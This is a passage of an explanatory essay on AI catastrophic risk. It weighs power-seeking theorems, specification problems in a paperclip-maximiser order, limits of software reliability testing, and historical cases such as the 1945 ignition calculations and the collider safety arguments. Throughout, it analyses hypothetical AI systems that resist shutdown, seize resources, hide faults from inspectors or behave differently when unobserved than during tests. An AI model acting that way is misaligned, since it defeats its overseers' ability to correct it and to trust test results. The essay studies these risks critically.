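0.05 × *k*/(*k* + 1).

That is 3.75% for *k* = 3 and 4.95% for *k* = 99, and it stays below 5% however many options we add. The result has reversed because the reward functions that favour staying on have become less likely, although each orbit still contains just as many of them. Turner and colleagues also say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

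A machine that always preferred "off" would be useless. Developers want a machine that works until someone asks it to stop and then stops, which is harder to arrange. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Training could even favour systems that prefer to stay on, because developers keep the systems that finish their tasks, and a system usually has to be on to finish a task. The 95% in the example is invented, and only evidence about real training can replace it, which is one reason experiments on language models matter.

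Counting end states raises another difficulty, because the world carries on after a machine is off, and a paperclip agent would care whether its owners kept making paperclips without it. If it could choose among *m* versions of being off, perhaps by leaving different instructions behind, the probability that staying on is optimal would be *k*/(*k* + *m*). With *m* equal to *k*, that is 50% again. An active agent can plausibly steer the world towards more outcomes than one that only leaves instructions, so *k* is probably larger than *m*. But somebody has to make that judgement about the world before applying the theorem.

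### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires picked at random from all possible desires. He thinks this concedes too much to defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis, but he grants it and asks which choices Sia would then be likely to make. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to repurpose humanity's atoms and the other is to carry on calculating pi.

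A bias appears when some choices lead to further choices. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and see tomorrow's. If there are many prizes, she is very likely to wait, because only one is available today and any of the later ones might be the one she wants most. The reasoning is the same as in the "off" model. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards acts with less uncertain consequences. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources.

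Sia could favour having more choices without favouring staying alive. Gallow's example is Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps her alive, or she can play, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so randomly chosen desires will often favour it. Survival usually keeps options open, but when the two conflict, the bias is towards open options. Gallow makes a similar point about people. They might threaten Sia's future choices, but they also force her to make decisions, so a world without them could contain fewer choices.

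Keeping its options open may also have drawbacks for the agent. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. The "off" model leaves out such drawbacks. Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that resisting shutdown subtracts 0.2 from the value of whichever state the agent then chooses. The probability that staying on is optimal falls from 75% to about 55% with three states to choose from, and from 99% to about 79% with 99. Gallow argues that anyone who says the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence is already assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want.

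Gallow's space of possible desires includes preferences about the acts themselves, so Sia may care about how she makes a choice as well as what comes of it. One can reasonably respond that many goals people would want to give a machine concern results, such as a cured patient or a full warehouse, and that the simpler models fit these goals better. Gallow's own results also give some support to the worry about shutdown, since he accepts that an agent inclined to keep its desires may not let people switch it off to change them. He doesn't think this makes extermination likely, just as people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but are still very unlikely to pick it.

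### Thorstad's missing step

David Thorstad, another philosopher, had already argued in a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that the leading theorems face several challenges. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people tend to conflate. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue them to the point where success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An argument for extinction risk needs something like the third claim, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

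His example is money, which would help him with many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. An artificial agent might likewise want power but have other goals that limit what it would do to get it.

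Nothing in the paperclip maximiser's goal weighs against harming people, so in its case the gap between Thorstad's weakest and strongest claims is as small as possible. His objection therefore doesn't refute the thought experiment, but it makes generalising from it much harder, because we would need some reason to expect real systems to resemble the maximiser in this respect.

The usual reason is misalignment, which comes in degrees. Thorstad's mild example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A dangerously misaligned system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values something else so much that it outweighs that harm. This is close to the condition in the theorem about resources, where an agent that cares about the human region will still exploit it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show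 what follows when the condition holds, but Thorstad objects that nobody has shown that it will hold.

Thorstad doubts that it will, partly because the clearest examples of misdirected training involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value collecting keys as well, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks a language model trained on text about nearly everything is much less likely to make this sort of mistake. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving tumours to all living people to speed up the research. It refused, and said its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

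This shows that the model could recognise an obvious misreading of its instructions. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real power, because a model can describe good conduct without having goals that would produce it. Thorstad mentions that agents with bad goals may have reasons to hide them, and that current systems are still hard to interpret. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The claim that a wide range of agents would disempower humanity is a large one, and it needs an argument that covers how much those agents want power and what else they want.

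### From staying on to killing everyone

Turner and colleagues apply their mathematics to the real world, writing that agents of the kind they study would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower other agents, so their account of harm to people is still a conjecture.

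The "off" model shows why it is hard to do better by counting. Suppose *k* is 99, so that staying on is optimal with probability 99%. If people die out in 98 of the 99 states that the agent could then choose, the model gives a 98% chance that its favourite state is one without people. If they die out in only one, the chance is 1%. Both cases have the same symmetry and the same 99% for staying on. They differ only in how many states we label as fatal, which the theorem does not determine.

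In the paperclip story, the theorems support the step at which the machine avoids being switched off. For a patient agent that acts optimally, keeping options open is the best policy under many goals, not just making paperclips. The theorems don't show how likely a real system is to have one of those goals, which depends on training. The resource theorems support a further step, at which the machine uses materials from places it doesn't care about, provided that doing so brings a net gain. Neither result establishes that the machine would cause extinction, which also requires a machine able to overcome human resistance, a plan for which people's deaths are useful or an acceptable side effect, and goals that give human life too little weight to rule the plan out.

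## The paperclip order treated as a software requirement

Software engineers would call the order given to the paperclip machine a requirement, and they have long experience with requirements that turn out to be wrong. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) argue that the paperclip maximiser is a problem of this kind. They compare the order "Make paperclips" to the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold without considering that this would include his food.

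Kaindl and Ferdigg, working at TU Wien in Vienna, thought they were the first to point this out, and they repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version, *Superintelligence Safety* (2023). But in 2014 MIRI had already divided research on the safety of general AI into work on requirements, which asks what people would want from such a system, and work on verification. Kaindl and Ferdigg explain in more detail, though, what engineers do with a requirement.

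*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Axetorn et al., 2026) describes requirements engineering as establishing the needs a system should serve, and the behaviour and constraints required to meet them. An engineer finds out who will use the system or be affected by it and asks them what they need. For the lift with the fast doors, she would have asked the owner who was going to ride in it. She then looks for conflicts between the answers, writes a specification, checks it with the people she asked, and revises it when they change their minds.

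### Writing the order down

Kaindl and Ferdigg worry that such an order may be ambiguous, so that people can read it in more than one way, or incomplete, so that it leaves out something that matters. They don't work through the paperclip example, but it is easy to do.

"Make paperclips" leaves at least three things open. It doesn't define a paperclip, so a plastic clip or a bent bit of wire might count. It sets no limit on what the machine may use up. It gives no number or date, so the machine can't tell when to stop. A human foreman would settle all three without noticing, because he knows what offices buy and whose wire is in the warehouse. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) explains why engineers could usually leave such gaps. Requirements were a way for people to communicate, and they only had to reduce ambiguity enough to guide the builders. When an AI system works directly from the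 requirement, more depends on the wording.

Suppose the owner hires a logician, who writes:

choose the plan *p* that maximises *N*(*p*)

Here *N*(*p*) is the number of objects for which the statement Clip(*x*) is true if the machine follows plan *p*. This is much less ambiguous, because two readers who agree about which objects are clips and what each plan would lead to must agree about which plan is best. But the rule still doesn't define Clip, and the other two questions now have terrible answers. The rule ranks plans only by the number of clips, so the machine may use up everything and should never stop.

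The owner complains, and the logician tries again with four conditions:

- *N*(*p*) = 1,000,000
- Clip(*x*) is true only if Steel(*x*) and Holds(*x*, 10 sheets) are true
- Uses(*p*) ⊆ Stock (everything the plan uses is in the warehouse stock)
- End(*p*) ≤ Friday, 6 p.m.

This is a respectable specification, but a careful reader could still find holes in it. If "Uses" covers only the metal that goes into the clips, the machine may take the whole town's electricity. If it covers everything that the plan changes, no plan passes, because running a wire-bending machine warms the air. The owner needs a definition in between, so he has to list the things he cares about, and he will probably forget some. "End" is also ambiguous, because the machine may send its last command at 5:59 on Friday after hiring contractors who will carry on for years. It might do this to make sure of its million clips,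 since an agent that loses nothing by taking another precaution always has some reason to take one.

One remedy is for the machine to ask the owner what he wants. Axetorn et al. describe a requirements agent, itself an AI system, that asks users follow-up questions before it writes a specification. This would help a machine that was trying to do what the owner meant, but a machine that already had *N*(*p*) as its final goal would have no use for his answers, except to predict what he might do to stop it.

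### What the symbols stand for

Logic removes ambiguity by fixing what follows from what. If Steel(*x*) is false, then Clip(*x*) is false. But logic can't determine which objects in the warehouse make Steel(*x*) true. Somebody has to connect the symbol to the world, which Kaindl and Ferdigg call grounding, and they expect this to leave loopholes however carefully people write the logic. For example, if the machine identifies clips through a camera, a million photographs of paperclips might satisfy the order.

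Adding a prohibition to make the order safe raises a similar difficulty. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) considers the rule "never kill a human" and supposes that the machine can already recognise humans perfectly. Its makers must still define "kill". Any list of methods, such as weapons and poisons, would be incomplete, and a machine with something to gain from a death would find a method that wasn't listed. If the makers instead forbade the machine to cause a death, they would have to define "cause". A factory that uses up a region's water causes deaths in one sense, but many people die of thirst only after several other things have also gone wrong.

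Jilk also proves that, for any set of rules an agent could always obey but might also break, no automatic procedure can decide for every possible agent whether it will always obey them. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent will, and this is easy if the agent never does anything. For agents that do act, Jilk considers a filter that compares each proposed action with the rules and substitutes a permitted one where necessary. The filter would be much easier to check than the agent, but its rules would have to cover motor movements and camera images, and the people writing them would again have to work out which movements lead to somebody's death.

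### Plans for a machine with its own goals

Engineers have a general formula for what they are trying to do when they satisfy requirements. Kaindl and Ferdigg take it, with simplified notation, from work by Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner:

*K*, *P* |∼ *G*, *Q*, *A*

*K* stands for assumptions about the domain, such as the warehouse holding two tonnes of wire and the power staying on. *G* is the goals of the people who want the system, here a million clips by Friday. *Q* covers quality, including exact constraints (each clip holds ten sheets) and vaguer aims (the factory shouldn't annoy the neighbours). *A* is people's attitudes, including preferences such as avoiding a night shift if possible. Given these, the engineer has to find *P*, a set of plans that satisfies the goals, quality constraints and preferences if the assumptions are true and the machine carries out the plans.

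The symbol in the middle means that the right-hand side follows from the left unless something unexpected turns up. If the wire is rusty, for example, the engineers withdraw their conclusion and plan again. Kaindl and Ferdigg think this is more realistic than strict logical proof. They are less happy that the formula treats *Q* as given, because much of an engineer's job is to turn a wish like "don't annoy the neighbours" into a decibel limit at the fence.

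Their main objection is that every goal in the formula belongs to a person, while the machine has no goals and only carries out the plan. Some methods do assign goals to software agents, by breaking people's goals down into smaller ones. If the engineers do this correctly, the agents' goals fit the people's. But the engineers assign these goals at the design stage, and Kaindl and Ferdigg assume that a superintelligence would form goals of its own while running. A later version of the formula, for systems that adapt, lets the machine switch between arrangements in response to events, but it too includes only people's goals.

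One could try to rescue the formula by adding the machine's goal to *K* as another fact about the domain. This might work if the goal were known and fixed. The engineers would then look for plans that the machine had reason to follow, much as an employer designs a bonus scheme. If the goal can change, they also have to predict the changes, and a wrong prediction makes *K* false after the machine has started work. With rusty wire, they could withdraw the plan, but a machine whose goal has changed may have good reason to stop them. An instrumental goal that nobody had in mind when writing *G*, such as avoiding shutdown, would have the same effect even if the final goal stayed the same.

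Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a new formula that covers both sets of goals and keeps them aligned while the machine's goals change, but they don't provide one. They also admit that a perfect specification would be useless if a malevolent machine ignored it.

### Harm with every part working

Cars contain plenty of software that could kill people. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, focuses on functions that fail and how to manage the failures. If a braking sensor stops sending readings, for example, the car should detect this and switch to a safe fallback. *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2020) argues that a superintelligence must not create hazards "even if none of its functions has a failure", and concludes that a new kind of safety requirement will be needed.

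Every part of the paperclip maximiser works. The camera counts the clips correctly, the planner finds the plan that yields the most clips, and the drills dig where the planner sends them. Adding a second planner in case the first failed wouldn't change the outcome, because both would produce the same plan.

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, give a more ordinary example. An AI agent monitoring a hospital patient mistakes a rare but harmless irregularity in the heartbeat for cardiac arrest and gives the patient a high-voltage shock. Almohammadi and colleagues consider the functional requirement satisfied, because nobody had required the agent to ask whether calling a human carer would be safer. The case is less clean than the paperclips because the agent also misread the heartbeat, which many engineers would count as a failure. But the missing requirement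 made the misreading much more dangerous. *Regret Dominates Surprise* suggests that designers hold workshops on the question "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?"

### Could anyone validate the requirement?

The owner still has to find out whether the requirement, however well written, is the right one. Neither Kaindl and Ferdigg's 2019 paper nor their 2020 paper claims that experiments can't establish this. But their account of the order, together with the usual idea of validation as trying the product out, suggests an argument to that effect. What follows is a reconstruction:

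1. To validate a requirement, someone has to observe the finished system in the setting where people will use it.
2. If a requirement would lead the system to destroy humanity, this shows only once the system could do irreversible harm.
3. Once the system could do irreversible harm, the first sign of the fault is the catastrophe.
4. Therefore, the observation that would refute the requirement is the catastrophe itself.

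If this argument is right, nobody can learn from validation that the requirement was wrong and survive to correct it. Each of the three premises is partly true.

Engineers would reject the claim about observing the finished system, because they routinely validate requirements before a system exists. Kaindl and Ferdigg planned to do the same, and were preparing online questionnaires for people of different ages, educational backgrounds and business sectors. They meant to turn the answers into a draft specification, send it back to the same people and revise it. They wanted to start early because a system might suddenly become superintelligent, and by then it could be too late to write requirements. But the online essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a physicist who spent several years at an engineering firm, calls it a mistake to work towards such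 specifications now.

A questionnaire would probably catch the missing limit in "Make paperclips", but it is less likely to catch problems nobody has thought of. Midas, the only person who had to approve his wish, would have approved it.

People can also check a requirement for flaws on paper. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends searching for loopholes, by hand or with automated tools, to help validate a specification. Computers can also look for contradictions, and MIRI quotes engineers working on autonomous aircraft who do this before anyone has written any code. Suppose each clip weighs a gram and the warehouse holds only 800 kilograms of wire. The logician's conditions then can't all be met, and it would be good to know this before the machine starts looking for a way around one of them.

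These methods are better at showing that a requirement is bad than that it is good. Jilk argues that people would need a complete model of the world, including human psychology, to confirm that a set of rules would lead only to acceptable outcomes. He calls attempts at validation "futile" for this reason, which applies whether or not a test would be fatal. But he is arguing only against certainty, and accepts that such methods may be useful in narrow domains and might give some confidence that one design is safer than another.

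Prototypes could undermine the claim that the fault shows only in a dangerous system. Suppose the owner first gives his order to a robot the size of a desk lamp, with a kilogram of wire. If it pulls the staples out of his documents for the metal, he learns, with little harm done, that he should specify whose metal the machine may use. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) develops a method based on this principle for machine learning systems, in which engineers treat failures as evidence for refining requirements and the assumptions behind them.

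The small robot can't reveal faults that depend on abilities it lacks. It will never hire contractors, for example, so it can't show that "End" fails to cover them. A more capable machine might also hide its faults from inspectors, a danger MIRI mentioned in 2014. So the premise is false for many faults in the order but may be true for the ones that matter most. The online essay *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* points out that if researchers can only experiment on stand-ins for superintelligence, they also have to work out whether progress on the stand-ins is progress on the real problem.

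A more modest approach is to validate the requirement in pieces. Bostrom's methods for limiting what a superintelligence can do include confining it and installing tripwires, which are tests that shut it down if they detect dangerous activity. Kaindl and Ferdigg think that engineers could write these as ordinary constraints using existing methods, but that methods for choosing the machine's motives would be much harder to write down. Engineers can test whether a shutdown switch works without having a superintelligence, although showing that a failure is very rare takes a great many trials.

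Almohammadi and colleagues have tried something like this with a rule for when an agent should hand control to a person. Their program estimates how much a user would regret the agent continuing, based on how many prompts it has sent and how often the user has been slow to respond, refused or given up. The designers set two thresholds before deployment. Above the lower one the agent must be more cautious, and above the higher one it must call a human. In simulations with 100 random seeds, the rule reduced undetected failures to nearly zero, compared with 96% for a system relying on sensors alone.

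This is useful evidence, but it mostly verifies that the rule does what its designers specified. Someone still has to decide where to set the thresholds. In one of the designers' examples, a care home resident takes fifteen seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected five. After five unanswered prompts, the regret score is 0.56, just below their default threshold of 0.6 but well above the 0.4 they suggest for life-critical uses. The simulation can't determine which threshold is right for the resident, but a trial with real residents and a nurse standing by could help.

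They also applied the rule to recorded runs of seven language models on 208 tasks with a harmful purpose. It made a meaningful difference only for the two models that already refused more than 80% of the tasks, raising the refusal rate of one from 84.1% to 90.9%. A safeguard can therefore pass its own test and still depend on the system it is attached to, which is a serious limitation for a plan to validate the safeguards now and add the superintelligence later.

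The remaining claim, that the first sign of the fault would be the catastrophe, holds only if the harm is extinction and nothing smaller comes first. "Irreversible harm" is too broad a condition, because people often learn from such harm. Engineers change lifts because of deaths in them, for example. There might be a stage at which a machine can poison a river but can't defeat the people who live beside it. If it poisoned the river by following its order exactly, that would show the order was wrong, and the owner would still be there to rewrite it.

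The debate about whether humanity gets only one attempt includes whether such a stage would last long enough to be useful. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the pessimistic side. It describes an AI's first real opportunity to betray people as a test in conditions fundamentally unlike any laboratory's. The owner could correct the order after the river and still not know how a machine strong enough to defeat him would carry out the new one.

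## Aircraft software, the 1945 bomb test and the particle collider

No safe trial can give the owner of the paperclip machine the assurance he needs. Others have faced a similar problem. Regulators certify airliners even though nobody has run their software long enough to show that it meets the required failure rate. In 1945 physicists exploded the first atomic bomb after some of them had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and later physicists switched on colliders that critics thought could destroy the Earth. They all had to rely on something other than a trial of the finished product, and some of these substitutes were much better than others.

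### Three billion hours

Suppose a program has the same chance *p* of failing every time it runs, and no run affects another. Its chance of getting through *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how high *p* could still be after *n* clean runs, statisticians usually rule out any value that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

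Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A hundred clean runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. For 99% confidence, the figures are about 4.6% and 4.6 million runs.

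Some safety-critical systems must meet a much stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted them to write about the problem in 1990. By the same rule, showing that a system meets such a requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years. If one of them failed during that time, the programmers would fix the fault, but the corrected software would, strictly speaking, be a new program with no test record.

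In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered two ways round this. One is to use reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of the corrected program from the record of failures found and fixed so far. They concluded that these models still require far too much testing.

The other way is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours, which meets the target. But separate teams may make mistakes on the same difficult case. If even one failure in a thousand is shared, shared failures alone occur about once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. Confirming by experiment that they are rarer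 than that would take about as much testing as using several versions was supposed to save.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that the required levels of dependability are often near or beyond the limits of what engineers can build, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (1996), Strigini and Fenton still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software goes into operation.

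Certifiers therefore look mostly at how developers made the software. The American avionics standard has required tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions affects the outcome. These tests are expensive, and researchers had trouble confirming that they help. Some regulators ask instead for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing the system to be easier to check, with few interacting parts and a structure that suits mathematical proof. A proof can cover every input, which no amount of testing can do, but it covers only what is written into the specification.

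Standards writers have been wary of deriving a failure rate from any of this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. The paper also discusses IEC 61508, a general safety standard. It highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

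Not everyone is so pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he accepts that it won't be practical in every case. He also argues that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Reliability is easier to test when the target is modest. Showing that an emergency shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a test rig could run in a few weeks.

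All of these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, mention a widely used search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java. After nine years, somebody found a bug that appears only on very long lists. The routine must have run correctly an enormous number of times, but those runs gave no bound on how often it would fail on very long lists, because hardly anyone had tried one.

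The mismatch could be much worse for an AI system that can recognise tests. Three million tests without a failure would bound its failure rate during tests at one in a million, but would put no bound on its failure rate when it believes nobody is testing it.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Before an experiment that might end the world, *n* is zero and the rule gives no bound. The approximation breaks down when *n* is 1, but the exact formula becomes 1 − *p* = 0.05. Surviving the first atomic explosion therefore ruled out only a risk above 95%, so the physicists' confidence had to come from something other than test results.

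They worried that the bomb would start a nuclear reaction in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they carry the same electric charge, but at a high enough temperature they would collide hard enough to react and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make it react too, the reaction would spread around the planet.

In Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose. The reactions heat the nuclei, which pass energy to electrons by colliding with them. Fast electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes without heating the air nearby. The reaction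 can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched. They also assumed that every reaction released as much energy as a particularly productive kind, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature.

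The margin shrank as the air got hotter. At around 10 million electronvolts, which is more than 100 billion degrees, the losses were only roughly twice the gains. The physicists called the shrinking margin a "disquieting feature". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the reassuring sentences on either side of this admission but leaves it out.

They had two reasons not to be too worried. Heating enough air to such a temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size of a cube ten metres on each side. In such a large mass of hot air, escaping light would also collide with electrons and carry away some of their energy. This effect, called Compton scattering, would cool the air further, which they concluded would make a chain reaction impossible.

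Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less certain at the end of the report. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but left open a distant chance that the air might burn in some less simple way. They wanted more work on the argument because it was complicated and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

They were also writing a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an unpublished report on the subject in 1943, but it isn't clear whether that report used the same reasoning. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions in July had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

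Later work made the margin of safety look much larger. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. They found that air could not sustain the reaction. The oceans could, but only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

### Compton's three in a million

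The best-known number in this story is puzzling because it is a probability, and a ratio of losses to gains isn't one. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, a physicist and a leader of the wartime project. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved to be more than about three in a million, but the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work went on.

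Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that anybody had calculated such a risk. When a professor of radiation physics revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In an interview published by Scientific American as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said it had never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire. He had been more careful soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

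The number has also changed in the retelling. Scientific American gives one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure, and a recent AI paper gives three in 100,000, ten times larger. Compton may well have had a threshold in mind, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* likewise presents the figure as his condition for going ahead. But an energy balance like the one in LA-602 could not have produced a probability unless someone also estimated the chance that the balance was wrong.

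A standard of three in a million is less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

### The reaction left out of Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American scientists detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

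As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers understood the relevant physics well enough, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7, a fuel ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. They were capable people working in a mature science, and they knew the stakes were high.

It is a little unfair to compare this error, a factor of two to four, with the margin of roughly two in LA-602 and conclude that the world was lucky. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to exaggerate the danger, so their calculation had room for some mistakes. Bravo does show that experts can leave out a process that matters more than everything they included, and LA-602 could not rule out an unknown way of burning. The Bravo designers learned about lithium-7 from the explosion and could correct their model, but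 a large enough omission of this kind in the ignition calculation would have left nobody to correct it.

### Cosmic rays and the colliders

Particle colliders smash tiny pieces of matter together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, critics suggested that a collision could destroy the Earth. It might create a black hole, or a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that converts whatever it touches into more of the same. It might also tip empty space into a lower-energy state, creating a bubble hostile to all life that would expand at the speed of light.

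For the collider, physicists had better evidence than a calculation, because similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with much more energy than any collider can reach. The Earth and the Moon have survived, and if such collisions could destroy worlds, astronomers should see the results. In the 3/*n* rule, *n* is the number of these collisions, which is enormous.

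The trials still have to resemble the planned experiment, and cosmic rays hitting the Moon don't quite do so. A strangelet made that way would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Moon, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. A 1999 analysis for RHIC dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets, which would end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars, the analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

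Survivorship is a harder problem, because only survivors can look back. Looking at other places helps with strangelets, since people could watch a star explode and survive. It doesn't help with the bubble, which would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming and everyone who looked at the sky would find it intact.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a way around this problem. If planets were often destroyed, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before much of the destruction had happened. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that the rate is low. They put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year. Their figure was more reassuring than the old one, but RHIC had by then been running for five years, relying on a flawed safety argument. Their correction depends on a model of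 when planets form, which could also be wrong.

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. Several physical theories imply that black holes this small would evaporate at once. If they didn't, cosmic rays would have made them too, and those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. The charged ones could have passed through only by losing their charge, which current physics suggests a non-evaporating black hole could not do. If that is also wrong, either a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or similar black holes would long ago have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

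Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, without giving a probability. But Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should take a number like that at face value. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but the people affected care about the probability of disaster, full stop. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

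P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so they allow only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. They also think disaster unlikely even if it is flawed, and put that at one in a thousand as well. The two terms are then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001,

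which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake. Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would make almost no difference to the total.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. A study of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on getting them right. The 1999 strangelet analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

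The weakest number in the example is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is wrong. If somebody makes an arithmetic mistake while proving that a dropped pencil won't destroy the world, it is still safe to drop the pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil seems as likely to end it as dropping it. For colliders, physicists had described possible mechanisms, even if they thought them very unlikely.

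That answers the pencil objection, but it doesn't show that the chance should be one in a thousand. If a physicist puts it at one in a billion, the correction becomes negligible. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what the value should be, and they think anyone who uses a very low value needs an argument for it. This seems right, although it puts a heavy burden on whoever wants to run the experiment.

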